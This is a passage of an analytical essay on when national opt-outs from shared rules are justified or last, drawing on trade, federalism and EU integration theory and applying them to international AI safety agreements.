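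That may be right for trade, but it would be little use for weapons safeguards, because a country that lets everyone, including foreign companies, publish dangerous models isn't protecting anyone's market. The concept of a public good would be more useful there. It raises its own problems of proof, but at least a tribunal would not have to trace a domestic benefit back to a foreign loss.

Robert Howse, an expert on international trade law, suggested comparing the harm a domestic policy does abroad with what the country gains from it. As Rodrik quotes him, he was concerned with cases where the harm is greater. Rodrik agreed that international rules are desirable for the typical cases, such as tariffs that exploit market power. But he did not accept harm abroad as a sufficient reason for such rules in general, because he thought outsiders had little business telling a country what its objectives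 ought to be. Howse's comparison would also rule out some policies whose harm nobody intended, such as lax supervision that costs a country's neighbours five times what it saves the country's banks.

Grossman and Sykes (2025), in *International Discipline of Government Subsidies*, accept part of Rodrik's case. They see little reason for governments to negotiate rules that stop other governments from wasting their own money, and add that nobody would bother to enforce such rules. But they treat harm to other countries as the main reason to restrict subsidies, and note that this harm does not necessarily depend on why a government pays the subsidy. Hoekman and Nelson (2020), in *Rethinking international subsidy rules*, likewise call for international cooperation on subsidies that affect competition across borders. For AI, effects are a more sensible test than motives, because an attack kills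 just as many people even if the country that published the model only wanted to help its start-ups.

Grossman and Sykes also count political effects as externalities. If a foreign subsidy closes a steelworks, a government may care more about the lost jobs than about somewhat larger savings spread among millions of shoppers. Counting political effects helps explain which treaties governments will sign. But using them to decide which opt-outs are justified would let governments opt out far too easily, because price effects would count again whenever they upset an influential industry.

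Rodrik also responds to an older argument for global rules. In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik argued that international commitments can help democracies resist domestic lobbies. A government under pressure to protect an inefficient industry can reply that a treaty forbids it. Rodrik answers that lobbies also influence treaties, and that drug companies and banks have shaped global rules to suit themselves. AI companies could do the same, for instance by lobbying for safety tests that only the largest developers can afford.

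Rodrik would instead allow global rules about how a country decides. A treaty could require a government to publish its evidence, hear the people affected and explain its reasons, but leave the decision to the government. This would suit many AI opt-outs with mostly domestic effects. Britain, for example, could be asked to publish the evidence for its rule on face recognition without having to adopt another country's rule.

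### Spillovers against differences in what people want

Even an effect of the right kind may be too small to justify a common rule, because common rules have drawbacks. Wallace Oates explained one of them in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralisation theorem covers public goods whose benefits stay within each local area and which local governments can supply as cheaply as a central one. If each local government supplies the efficient amount for its own area, the result is at least as good as when a central government supplies the same amount everywhere. It is better if people in different areas want different amounts.

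Suppose two countries rate how freely the police should use face recognition, from 0 to 10. One wants 2 and the other wants 8. A common rule of 5 is three points from what each wants. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, each country's dissatisfaction is 9. If they wanted 4 and 6, it would be only 1. A common rule therefore causes much more dissatisfaction when countries disagree widely than when they disagree slightly.

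The theorem assumes that there are no spillovers. When there are, each country's choice harms the other, and a common rule may be worth some dissatisfaction. Wohlgemuth and Brandi (2006), in *Strategies of Flexible Integration and Enlargement of the European Union*, add that differences between members make rules slower and harder to agree on. Majority voting makes agreement easier but leaves more people living with rules they opposed, while requiring unanimity reduces that number but lets a single government hold up everyone else.

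*International Unions* (2005), by Alberto Alesina, Ignazio Angeloni and Federico Etro, models countries that decide together on public goods or policies that spill across borders. The trade-off between the benefits of coordination and the loss of independent policy determines which countries join and what the union does. In the model, requiring the same policy from every member makes the union smaller, can keep new members out, and leads it to centralise too much. Letting members' policies differ reduces these problems. In a 2001 version of the paper, the union also has fewer members when countries differ more or when it takes on more policies. A worldwide AI agreement that covered weapons, face recognition, copyright and chatbots for children could therefore lose members it needed for the rule on weapons.

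Çelebi and Papaioannou (2022), in *International Unions and Integration*, point out that such results depend on how countries react to each other. In the earlier models, a country has less reason to act when others do more. Çelebi and Papaioannou instead assume that each country gains more from integrating when others integrate further, as with common product standards. In their model, a union can then grow and deepen at the same time. Mutual recognition of AI safety tests might work like this, because a test certificate is more useful when more countries accept it. Restraint in releasing models probably would not, since a country already made safer by others' restraint may see less need for its own.

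Harstad (2006), in *Flexible Integration*, derived an exact condition for when opt-outs do more good than harm. He compared a flexible arrangement, in which each country joins only if it wants to, with a rigid one, in which a majority vote decides whether everyone takes part or nobody does. Three quantities matter:

- *h* is the gap between what the keenest and the most reluctant country would get from joining if they ignored everyone else.
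- *e* is the benefit a participating country gets from the others if all of them take part.
- *q* is the corresponding benefit to a country that stays out. It is smaller than *e* if the members can exclude outsiders from part of the benefit.

On average across the circumstances the countries might face, the flexible arrangement is better if and only if *h*(*h* + 4*q*)/4 is greater than *e*(*h* + 3*q*).

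For a pure club good, where outsiders get nothing, *q* is 0 and opt-outs are better when *h* is more than 4 times *e*. For a pure public good, where outsiders benefit as much as members, *q* equals *e* and opt-outs are better when *h* is more than about 3.46 times *e*. In both cases, large differences between countries favour opt-outs and large externalities favour a common rule.

Two examples with a public good and *e* = 1 show how this works. Suppose the most willing country would gain 3 by joining, the least willing would lose 7, and the others are spread evenly between them. If joining is voluntary, the 30 per cent that gain will join, and the total benefit is 0.75 per country. This is close to the ideal of 0.80, which would require 40 per cent to join because each country that joins also benefits the others by 1. A majority would vote against the project, leaving a benefit of zero. Now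 suppose the countries are spread evenly between a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 1.5. If joining is voluntary, only a quarter join and the benefit is about 0.31 per country, compared with 0.5 if everyone has to take part.

In Harstad's model, opt-outs do slightly better with public goods than with club goods, because outsiders still enjoy a public good that others supply, so less is lost when they stay out. This is surprising, because Christopher Lord thought opt-outs might need limits for public goods and more freedom for clubs. The model also assumes that every country that joins adds the same amount, so it does not cover cases where one country can undo much of what the others have achieved by publishing a dangerous AI model. It fits shared work better, such as paying for safety research, where nine out of ten countries can produce nine-tenths of the result.

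Harstad also found that governments can usually do better by combining the two arrangements than by using either alone. An agreement can be written to take effect only if enough countries join. Russia, for example, could not leave it to others to cut emissions under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, because the treaty would not have come into force without its ratification. In his model, such a minimum helps if *h* is smaller than *e* + *q*. An agreement can also become compulsory for everyone once a large enough share of countries wants it. The best threshold is always below 100 per cent, and it should be lower when the externality is large and higher when countries differ a lot. A country could therefore be allowed to opt out of an AI agreement while half the world stays outside it, but lose that right once nearly everyone else has joined.

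Harstad argues that majorities impose common rules too often once countries know how those rules would affect them, so he recommends settling participation rules in advance. For AI, that would mean deciding who may opt out before governments know which of them will host the leading developers. It is already too late to do this for the most advanced models.

### Ten countries and one opt-out

Suppose ten countries share a rule, and one of them would gain 6 by opting out. If each of the other nine would lose 1 as a result, they would lose 9 in total. The ten countries together would be 3 worse off, so the common rule is better. If each would lose only 0.5, the total loss would be 4.5, and the opt-out should stand because the ten together would be 1.5 better off.

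Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, the parties would reach the efficient result no matter who held the right at the start, although who held it would affect who paid.

If leaving is worth 6 to the country and the nine others would lose 9 in total, the common rule survives whichever side holds the right. If the country has a right to opt out, the nine can pay it to stay in. It will want at least 6 and they will pay at most 9, so any payment between those amounts leaves everyone better off than the opt-out would. If instead the nine have a right to the common rule, the country would have to offer them at least 9 for permission to leave. That is more than leaving is worth to it, so it stays and nobody pays.

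When the other nine countries lose 4.5 in total, the country leaves whichever side holds the right. If it has the right to leave, the nine would pay at most 4.5 to keep it, which is less than the 6 it gains by leaving. If they have the right to the common rule, the country can pay them between 4.5 and 6 to let it leave. A payment of 5.4, for example, would give each of the nine 0.6 for a loss of 0.5.

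So the total does not determine what is fair. Bellamy and Kröger want an arrangement to leave no member state worse off. Under that condition, the country that gains 6 would have to compensate the others, and it would still gain overall. If the whole loss of 4.5 fell on one small neighbour, the total would be the same but the case for compensation would be much stronger. Some losses, such as a people losing its ability to govern itself, should not be allowed even with compensation. International law avoids much of this arithmetic because the duty to prevent cross-border harm applies only to "significant" harm.

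Giving the country the right to opt out also creates a bad incentive. If the other nine pay one member to keep the rule, the next has a reason to threaten to leave. Suppose every country could gain 6 by leaving, and each departure reduced every other country's benefit by 1. If all ten left, each would gain 6 and lose 9, ending up 3 worse off even though each had acted in its own interest. If each departure reduced the others' benefit by only 0.5, each country would gain 6 and lose 4.5 when all ten left, so the common rule would not be worth having.

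Bargaining is hard in practice. The nine have to agree on how to share the payment, and each would rather let the others pay. If three refuse, the remaining six can offer at most 6, which leaves nothing to gain from a deal. When nearly 200 governments are involved and each has an incentive to exaggerate its losses, who holds the right at the start will often determine the outcome as well as who pays. That is a reason to give the right to the people whom an opt-out would harm.

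### Unlikely but enormous harms

The losses from an AI opt-out may be close to zero in most years and enormous in a single year. Analysts usually compare such a risk with a steady gain by calculating the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose that publishing a model brings a country a gain of 6 and adds a small chance of a disaster in which the other nine countries would lose a total of 90,000. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 9, more than the gain, and the common rule should hold. If it is 1 in 20,000, the expected loss is 4.5, less than the gain, and the country should be allowed to opt out. The decision depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities, and Guerra has warned that it is very hard to test how much a model helps across all the steps to an attack.

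The largest disasters may also account for much of the total expected harm. Suppose the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 1,000, and attacks ten times as deadly are always ten times rarer. Each size, from a thousand deaths to a billion, then adds one expected death, for a total of seven. An analyst who dismissed attacks that kill more than a million people as science fiction would count only four of the seven. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) showed for climate change that if the probabilities of larger losses fall slowly enough, the expected loss has no limit.

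Irreversible effects raise a different problem. A government can switch off face recognition cameras if they turn out badly, but nobody can recall published model weights. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop land whose value if left undeveloped is uncertain. They found that if better information may arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value that a simple comparison of expected gains and losses leaves out.

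Suppose releasing a model would benefit a country by 6 and is equally likely to do no harm or to harm other countries by 9. The expected harm is 4.5, so the release passes the test. But suppose a year of testing would show whether the model is harmful, and the delay would reduce the benefit to 5. Releasing the model now yields 6 minus 4.5, or 1.5 on average. Waiting yields 2.5 on average, because there is an even chance that the model proves harmless and is released for a gain of 5, and otherwise it is not released. Waiting is better, even though an immediate release would do more good than harm on average. If the country could withdraw the model, it could release it now and take it back if it proved harmful.

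Irreversible harm is also harder to compensate. A country that gained 6 could never pay for damage of 90,000 afterwards, and no payment can compensate people who have died. It could pay for the risk in advance or buy insurance, but only if someone could estimate the probability reasonably well and was willing to cover losses that large. The other countries might reasonably refuse to accept the risk at any price.

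Enormous harms also bring back the problem of a test that forbids everything. Someone can describe a path from almost any technology to the end of civilisation, and if the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability makes the expected loss greater than any ordinary gain. A sensible test would therefore require a mechanism that specialists find credible, and some evidence for its steps, before counting the expected loss. Unlike the cameras in Croydon, help with biological weapons meets this standard, although people disagree about how likely an attack is.

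Delay can cause irreversible losses too, for example if an open model would have helped a laboratory find a treatment sooner. The argument for waiting also depends on someone learning something in the meantime. If nobody is testing the model, the country loses 1 for each year it waits and learns nothing.

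## What integration theory says about opt-outs under high interdependence

Political scientists who study how long opt-outs last have looked mainly at the EU. People often summarize their work as the claim that opt-outs are untenable when countries depend heavily on one another, because the outsiders will eventually have to join.

That claim merges three theories. Neofunctionalists and liberal intergovernmentalists explain why interdependence makes governments want common rules. The model by Schimmelfennig and colleagues explains why some countries refuse rules that they seem to need. Alkuin Kölliker's theory, on which Schimmelfennig later built, predicts whether those countries will join afterwards. These theories are about what governments are likely to do, so they can show that an opt-out is unstable but not that it is unjustified.

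### Why interdependence makes governments want common rules

In liberal intergovernmentalism, which Andrew Moravcsik developed in the 1990s, governments cooperate when they can't get what they want by acting alone. Suppose criminals keep using a model released abroad to attack a country's hospitals, and the hospitals complain to their government. Tightening its own law wouldn't reach the foreign developer, so the government has a reason to seek a common rule.

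What a government gets from negotiations depends on how badly it needs a deal. *Grand theories, differentiated integration* (Schimmelfennig and Winzen, 2019) applies this to opt-outs. Changing the EU treaties requires every member's consent, so a government content with the existing rules can threaten to veto a new treaty, then drop the threat in return for an exemption. A country that hosts leading AI developers and feels able to defend itself could do the same if the other governments needed its signature. Schimmelfennig and colleagues think unequal dependence matters less than this suggests, since governments can usually bargain over it as long as everyone gains something, but even on their view a country that needs the others less can hold out for better terms.

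Ernst Haas set out neofunctionalism in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the community in which six countries had pooled their coal and steel industries. Neofunctionalists expect integration in one area to create pressure for integration in others, which they call spillover. A common market in coal works badly if railways charge more to carry foreign coal, so governments that have agreed on the market come under pressure to agree on freight rates too. Companies that trade across borders and officials of the new common institutions add to the pressure.

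The same could happen with AI. If ten countries accepted one another's safety tests, a careless laboratory in one could let an unsafe model into all ten. The countries would soon want common rules for laboratories, and probably common accident reports.

Schimmelfennig and Winzen point out that neofunctionalists have reasons to expect early opt-outs to multiply, as well as reasons to expect spillover to bring everyone in eventually. Once the most reluctant countries are outside, the others find it easier to agree on further steps, which widens the gap. Institutions that serve only some members, such as the European Central Bank, have less interest in making everyone follow the same rules. Countries inside and outside also invest in their own arrangements, which makes switching harder. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig describe a voting model by Christian Jensen and Jonathan Slapin with a similar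 result. When sceptical countries opt out, the deciding vote passes to a keener country, and the rules that follow may be even harder for the sceptics to accept.

### Six combinations of interdependence and politicisation

A government may want a common rule that its voters reject. Schimmelfennig and colleagues argue that interdependence pushes countries towards common rules and politicisation holds them back. Before the Maastricht Treaty, most voters left European integration to their governments. Since then, referendums and parties opposed to integration have made it a public dispute.

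The brake is strongest for what political scientists call core state powers, such as the army, the currency and public administration. Governments can bargain over fishing quotas by offering money or concessions elsewhere, but they have little room to bargain that way over a currency that people regard as part of their country's identity.

The model also asks whether an issue is about equally politicised everywhere or much more so in some countries than in others. This gives six combinations:

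| Interdependence | Politicisation | Difference between countries in politicisation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Large | Strong common rules, with opt-outs for some members |
| High | High | Small | Weak rules for all members |
| High | Low | Makes no difference | Strong rules for all members, which some non-members may adopt too |
| Low | High | Large | Weak rules, with opt-outs for some members |
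| Low | High | Small | Weak rules for all members |
| Low | Low | Makes no difference | Weak rules for all members |

Rules count as strong here if members make them jointly through common institutions or hand the decision to a central body. Under weak rules, governments coordinate but keep all or nearly all of their power to decide.

High interdependence leads to three results in the table, and only one is a strong set of rules that binds every member. The standard example is the EU's internal market. Its members are closely tied by trade, and most voters do not see product standards as a threat to their nation. Outsiders may even adopt the rules, as Norway and Switzerland have done in large part. Their voters have rejected closer ties in referendums, but about two thirds of Switzerland's external trade is with the EU, and Norway's share is higher.

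The euro is an example of how high interdependence combined with national hostility to integration produces opt-outs. Schimmelfennig and colleagues describe Britain, Denmark and Sweden, which stayed out, as countries with strong national identities and a long record of hostility to integration. These three were not the members least dependent on the internal market, nor the ones whose economies were least suited to the currency.

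If an issue is highly politicised everywhere, every government avoids committing to a strong rule, so there is none to opt out of. An agreement on safeguards against AI-assisted weapons could fail this way if all the major governments came to regard their best models as military assets. The shared danger would be as large as before, but none of them would let a common body decide what they could build.

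When interdependence is low, governments have little reason to agree on strong rules. Police use of face recognition is probably such a case. Politicisation may then lead some countries to seek opt-outs, but even participating countries give up little.

From this model, the authors hypothesise that strong common rules require high interdependence, but that high interdependence is not enough to produce them. Where interdependence is high, they expect some members to opt out if, and only if, politicisation differs enough between countries. If interdependence then grows further, the willing countries have more reason to strengthen their rules, but the reluctant ones still have voters who object. The authors therefore expect opt-outs to persist as long as interdependence keeps growing, which is nearly the opposite of the popular claim.

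Their evidence illustrates the model more than it tests it. They examined three policies, the internal market, the currency and defence, and judged by plausibility how interdependent and politicised each one was. They also assumed that some countries are always more Eurosceptic than others, so they could not compare evenly and unevenly politicised policies. Defence fits two of the model's six combinations of interdependence and politicisation. They count referendums as a sign of politicisation, but Denmark got its opt-outs through a referendum, so the explanation for Denmark comes close to being circular.

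### What nine treaties show about who gets an opt-out

In 2009 Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks proposed a theory of politicisation called postfunctionalism. They argued that people care about governing themselves as a community, whether or not a larger union would serve them better. European integration used to be a matter for interest groups, which argued about who gained and who lost. When it became an issue in elections and referendums, identity became more important, and people who feel exclusively Danish or British are less willing to share power with foreigners.

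Schimmelfennig and Winzen tested this theory against the two older ones on nine EU treaties, from Maastricht to a 2016 agreement on a fund for failing banks. For each country and each policy area under negotiation, they checked whether the country ended up exempt from the new rules. The Maastricht Treaty alone covered 28 areas, and the full study has 1,795 observations from 24 countries.

Nearly all the exemptions concerned core state powers, as postfunctionalists would expect. Countries where more people identified only with their nation were also more likely to have an exemption. Having a Eurosceptic party in government seemed to matter too, though this is less certain. Whether a country held a referendum on the treaty made little difference.

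The other theories also received some support. In line with liberal intergovernmentalism, unusually rich and unusually poor countries had more exemptions. Where the country, policy and treaty were already somewhat prone to opt-outs, a country whose income per head was about $8,000 above or below the EU average was some 40 percentage points more likely to have an exemption than a country close to the average. Earlier opt-outs in a policy area made new ones more likely, as neofunctionalists would predict. A model that combined all three theories identified up to 30 percentage points more of the actual opt-outs than any single theory.

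The study can't show whether high interdependence makes opt-outs untenable, because the researchers did not measure how far each policy's effects crossed borders, which they mention as one of the factors their theories leave out. They also counted exemptions from new rules at the time governments agreed on them, so the data show who gets an opt-out but not how long it lasts.

### Which benefits draw outsiders in

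Free travel and climate protection both make countries depend on one another, but they give outsiders different incentives to join. People from a country outside a free-travel area have to show their passports at its border, whereas a country outside a climate agreement still benefits from the members' lower emissions.

Kölliker (2001), in *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union?*, built a theory on this difference. The most important feature of a good is whether members can keep outsiders from enjoying it. It also matters whether each user's benefit grows, stays the same or shrinks when others use the good. Together these features give six types of good. Kölliker found that excludable network goods attract reluctant countries most strongly and common-pool resources least. If excludability always outweighs the other feature, the full order from strongest to weakest is:

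- Excludable network goods: each member benefits more as others join, and outsiders get nothing. Mutual recognition of AI safety tests is an example.
- Club goods: a program for detecting AI-written malware, which members develop and keep to themselves, works as well for ten governments as for five. Outsiders have a reason to join, but it does not grow with the club.
- Private goods: members can shut outsiders out, and whatever one of them uses is gone for the rest. Computing time on a shared machine for safety research is an example. An outsider would like some, but its share would be smaller in a larger group.
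- Non-excludable network goods: everyone can use them, and they become more useful as more people do. A published format for reporting AI accidents would be one. A country might adopt the format because everyone else has, without signing the agreement or paying for its upkeep.
- Public goods: an outsider enjoys them anyway, as with safety from catastrophic misuse of AI, so by joining it would take on costs and gain little.
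- Common-pool resources: as with fish stocks, every country that joins and holds back leaves more for those outside, so staying out becomes more attractive.

Kölliker's 2001 article applied the theory to four European policies. The single currency, the Schengen free-travel area and the Dublin Convention on asylum were largely excludable network goods, and he counted all three as successes. Tax harmonisation, where governments had made very little progress, was a common-pool problem. Companies and savers can move their money, so if most countries agree to keep taxes up, a country that stays out can attract more of that money by keeping its taxes low.

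Kölliker's later comparison of 15 cases, from the mid-1980s to the end of the 1990s, also supported the theory, but Holzinger and Schimmelfennig point out that some of the cases did not fit it. The euro did not draw in the countries that had opted out, probably because their governments had lost referendums or expected to lose them. Britain eventually gave up its opt-out from common social policy because a new government held different views, not because the policy had become more attractive. Kölliker acknowledged that ideology and domestic politics could override the incentives he described.

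In *Common Goods, Matrix Games and Institutional Response*, Holzinger argues that different common goods create different problems and need different institutions. Researchers have traditionally treated them all as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. A government that opts out of mutual recognition of safety tests may be waiting until enough other countries have joined. With a public good, wider membership won't persuade the outsider to join, because it is still better off outside when everyone else has joined.

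A good can also change type. Anghel and Jones (2025), in *From Club to Commons*, argue that the EU may have begun as a club but soon turned into a system of common-pool resources. An AI model can stop being excludable in a day, if its developer publishes the weights.

Restraint in releasing models also has something in common with restraint in fishing, because countries that stay out can gain when others hold back. If thirty countries forbid their developers to publish a certain kind of model, people who want one will look elsewhere, and developers in the remaining countries will gain users each time another country joins the ban. Governments of those countries may then find staying out more attractive than they would if restraint were purely a public good.

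### Why opt-outs may be "unlikely or short-lived"

Schimmelfennig later listed several conditions that decide whether a union can supply the opt-outs its members want. Enough countries must take part to make the common policy worthwhile. Insiders and outsiders must have little effect on each other. The policy should not depend on the strong helping the weak, since members with the lightest burdens opt out when burden-sharing is voluntary. A common fund to compensate victims of AI attacks would have this problem if the countries that felt safest could decline to pay into it.

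Whether a government can opt out also depends on existing institutions. Willing governments can go ahead without permission where no common rules exist, but once a policy is deeply integrated, members that want less of it need the others' consent. David Cameron needed that consent when he tried to limit the free movement of EU citizens to Britain before the Brexit referendum. The other governments offered a temporary brake on some welfare benefits, but the measure was open to every member and needed collective approval, so it was not a British opt-out.

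A government that dislikes one EU rule usually has to accept it or leave the EU entirely, losing access to the single market and the other benefits of membership. It would lose much less by leaving a worldwide treaty that dealt only with dangerous AI models.

Integration theory comes closest to the popular claim in its condition about how insiders and outsiders affect each other. If cooperation hurts outsiders, for instance because investors prefer countries inside a common market, the outsiders have a reason to join. If it benefits them, they have a reason to stay out, and members may start to question why they are contributing. Either way, Schimmelfennig concludes, opt-outs will be "unlikely or short-lived". In the first case the outsiders join, while in the second the insiders give up cooperating or never start.

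His account of the EU's asylum crisis of 2015 and 2016 shows how the benefits can discourage outsiders from joining. Greece and Italy received most of the people who crossed the Mediterranean, Germany and Sweden took in many who travelled on, and all four wanted to share the burden more widely. Many other members, especially in central and eastern Europe, refused. The willing countries could have shared the asylum seekers among themselves, but that would not have reduced their combined burden. A better system might also have attracted more people to the countries that ran it, while those outside kept free travel. He thought such an arrangement would reward free-riding and tempt the insiders to defect.

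The willing countries could have changed those incentives by threatening to expel the others from the free-travel area. That would have tied free travel, which they could withhold, to a benefit they could not withhold. But the free-travel rules are now part of the EU treaties, and nobody believed the members would renegotiate the treaties for this purpose.

### The outsider that has no reason to join

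An example with ten countries shows how free-riding can last. Each country that adopts an AI safeguard pays 9 and produces a benefit of 2 for every country, including itself. A country that adopts the safeguard alone therefore loses 7. If all ten adopt it, each receives 20 and pays 9, for a gain of 11.

Five countries can still gain by starting without the others. Each of them receives 10 and pays 9, for a gain of 1, while the five outsiders receive 10 and pay nothing. An outsider that joined would receive 12 and pay 9, so it stays out because its gain would fall from 10 to 3. If a member left, the benefit would drop to 8 and the remaining four would lose money by going on. A member that expects the others to give up if it leaves therefore has a small reason to stay. Half the world can free-ride on the other half for as long as costs and benefits remain the same.

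This example assumes that one country's restraint is worth the same whatever the others do. The value of safeguards against dangerous models probably depends more on other countries. If a single outsider published such models and halved the benefit of everyone else's restraint, then even with nine members, each would receive a benefit of only 9 at a cost of 9. The members would have no reason to continue. That opt-out would be untenable in the popular claim's terms, but it would end the safeguard without making the outsider want to join.

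Kölliker and Schimmelfennig mostly discuss how the insiders' cooperation affects outsiders, so their theories give less guidance on a country that endangers the insiders. The insiders have a grievance, but the danger to them does not by itself give the outsider a reason to change its conduct, so an unjustified opt-out could well last. The outsider may limit the most dangerous releases to protect its own population, but it can do that without joining.

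### Where the popular claim holds

High interdependence makes opt-outs hard to sustain when members can withhold the benefits from outsiders and voters in the reluctant country do not see staying out as part of their identity. Mutual recognition of AI safety tests probably meets both conditions. A government that stayed out would face pressure from its own developers each time another large market joined, and few of its voters would care which laboratory did the testing.

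The claim that interdependence brings in holdouts fails when staying out has become a matter of national identity, even if it costs a country real money. It also fails for benefits that reach everyone, unless the insiders can tie them to something they can withhold. Catastrophic-risk safeguards produce such benefits, and they could easily become a matter of sovereignty too, since they limit what a country may do with technology that its government considers vital to its defence. Interdependence creates a strong case for common safeguards, but it may take a very long time to bring in the last holdouts.

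Getting countries to sign would not end free-riding either. Zuleeg (2025) observes in *The end of European public goods* that EU members have found ways to free-ride inside the EU's own structures. He thinks this has become a bigger problem because common projects now mostly distribute costs, whereas they once promised benefits. A government could sign an agreement on dangerous AI models for the sake of good relations and then employ too few inspectors to enforce it.

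## Opt-outs that lasted and opt-outs that ended

Denmark has stayed out of the euro since the currency began. Since 1982 its central bank has held the krone steady, first against the German mark and now against the euro, by buying and selling kroner and adjusting interest rates. Danish monetary policy therefore follows that of the European Central Bank, as Danmarks Nationalbank's *Annual Report 2024* explains. The opt-out has lasted anyway, so dependence on others is not enough to end one.

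### The euro

Denmark belongs to ERM II, which links the currencies of some non-euro EU members to the euro. Countries that want to adopt the euro must first spend at least two years in ERM II. But according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Questions regarding fixed exchange rate policy*, Denmark takes part only to support its fixed rate of 746.038 kroner per 100 euro, from which the krone may move 2.25 per cent either way. The range given in the Czech National Bank's *Denmark's monetary policy* shows that since 2010 the krone has hardly ever been more than half a per cent from the agreed rate.

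Schimmelfennig and colleagues rate interdependence in monetary policy as high, partly because investors in the EU can move money freely across borders and speculate against a currency. Denmark faced such speculation in early 2015. Switzerland had just given up its limit on the franc's rise against the euro, and investors bet that Denmark would let the krone rise too. Danmarks Nationalbank cut its deposit rate to minus 0.75 per cent, which made kroner less attractive to hold, and Denmark kept its fixed exchange rate.

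The effects run mostly from the euro countries to Denmark. The ECB's decisions determine what Danes pay on their loans, but Denmark has no vote on them. A steady krone does the euro countries almost no harm. The opt-out lasts mainly because Danish voters rejected the euro in 2000 and no government has asked them again. The fixed exchange rate probably helps too. It gives Danish exporters much of the stability they would get from the euro, so they have less reason to campaign for joining.

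Sweden lets the krona rise and fall and sets its own interest rates. When the krona falls, Swedish trucks become cheaper abroad, which hurts rival manufacturers and helps truck buyers. The harm test normally excludes price effects like this one.

Unlike Denmark, Sweden is legally expected to adopt the euro eventually. The ECB assesses Sweden's progress every two years, but assesses Denmark only if Denmark asks. Sweden meets the criteria for prices, public finances and interest rates, according to CDE Almería's *El informe de convergencia examina los avances de los estados miembros*, a summary of the European Commission's June 2026 report. But it has not entered ERM II, and the ECB (2026) found that its laws were not fully compatible with the euro. Sweden treats entry into ERM II as voluntary, and by staying out it has avoided adopting the euro without a formal opt-out.

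That may change, but probably not soon. On 27 November 2026 the four parties of Sweden's incoming government agreed to commission an inquiry into the advantages and disadvantages of the euro. The parties hold only 136 of the 349 seats in parliament and have set no date for a referendum (Pedersen, *Will Sweden join the euro?*, 2026), though one of them, the Liberals, wants a vote in 2030. A poll in June found only 28.7 per cent of Swedes in favour of giving up the krona, down more than three points from a year earlier (European Pravda, *Більшість шведів не підтримує вступ країни до єврозони*, 2026).

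The euro started with eleven countries, and ten more have joined, most recently Bulgaria in January 2026. Greece had failed to meet the criteria in time for the launch, and the other nine entered the EU later, already committed to adopting the currency. None of the ten had negotiated an exemption or voted to stay out, so the euro's growth is weak evidence about whether a reluctant country eventually gives in.

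Denmark and Sweden remain exceptions to Kölliker's theory. The 2014 model by Schimmelfennig and colleagues fits them better because it predicts that such opt-outs will persist, but they built it already knowing what had happened in the euro's first fifteen years. The twelve years since then are a fairer test, and so far both opt-outs have persisted, as the model predicts.

### The common bank supervisor

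The ECB began supervising the largest banks in the euro countries on 4 November 2014. EU members outside the euro may ask to join this banking union. Lord reports an estimate that, by joining, Britain would have received 27 per cent of the benefits and borne 15 per cent of the costs, while Sweden would have received 11 per cent of the benefits and borne 2 per cent of the costs.

These are shares of two different totals, so they do not show by themselves that either country would have gained. Britain would have gained if the banking union's total benefits were more than about 56 per cent of its total costs, and Sweden if they were more than 18 per cent. Both countries would therefore have gained if the total benefits exceeded the total costs.

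Britain and Sweden both stayed out of the EU's banking union. Their banks and the members' banks were highly interdependent because they lent to one another across borders. The two countries could free-ride on the members' supervision, and could endanger the members by supervising their own banks badly. The members had some protection, because the ECB can supervise the larger subsidiaries that outside banks own in the euro area, but they have no such control over an AI model that people can download from abroad.

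The terms for outsiders help to explain the refusals. A country that joins the banking union without adopting the euro gets a seat on the board that prepares the ECB's supervisory decisions, but not on the Governing Council, which has the final say. Britain was also unwilling to hand over supervision of the City of London, and it protected itself in another way. Before the banking union started, it secured a voting rule in the European Banking Authority, which writes detailed rules for banks throughout the EU. Important decisions there would need a majority of the countries inside the banking union and a majority of those outside it.

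Britain's opt-out lasted until it left the EU in 2020, and Sweden and Denmark are still outside the banking union. Bulgaria and Croatia joined in October 2020, before they had the euro, but both were preparing to adopt it and have since done so. According to the ECB's *Convergence Report* (2026), a country must join the common supervision by the day it adopts the euro, so both would have had to join by then anyway. The banking union therefore has the same 21 members as the euro area, and no country that wanted to keep its own currency is in it.

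Nordea, the largest Nordic bank, moved its head office from Stockholm to Helsinki in October 2018, which put it under the ECB's supervision. It had been in dispute with the Swedish government over bank fees, and it also wanted the same rules as its European competitors. A company can therefore leave its country's opt-out by moving, even if the country keeps it. Sweden's share of the benefits was estimated at 11 per cent before the move and probably shrank afterwards. The gain from joining can therefore change a good deal while the opt-out stays the same.

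### The defence exemption that Denmark gave up

Denmark was also exempt from EU defence policy. It sent no troops on EU military missions and took no part in foreign policy decisions with defence implications. When the EU took over a peacekeeping mission in Bosnia from NATO in 2004, Danish soldiers had to leave. Denmark used the exemption 235 times in 29 years, according to a tally by the Danish think tank Europa reported in TRT World's *Danes go to polls to decide on joining EU's common defence policy*.

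In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine. Within two weeks the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, had called a referendum on ending the country's exemption from EU defence cooperation, and eleven of the fourteen parties in parliament supported her. On 1 June about 67 per cent of voters agreed, and the exemption ended a month later.

Danes suddenly needed their neighbours more, and a long-lived opt-out ended in little more than four months. This looks like good evidence for the popular claim that outsiders have to join when countries depend heavily on one another.

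Schimmelfennig and colleagues had classed defence as an area of low interdependence, where they expected common rules to be weak. Europeans relied on the United States and NATO for their security more than on each other, and after the Cold War they faced no major military threat. The common rules were indeed weak, since EU governments decided on defence unanimously and each chose which missions to join.

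The end of the exemption is harder to fit into their model. If interdependence stayed low, Denmark had little reason under the model to hurry into EU defence. If the invasion raised it, the opt-out should have lasted for as long as Danes were unusually hostile to sharing power over defence. Perhaps the war removed that difference, since most Danish parties now wanted what other governments wanted. That is plausible, but the main evidence for it is the vote itself.

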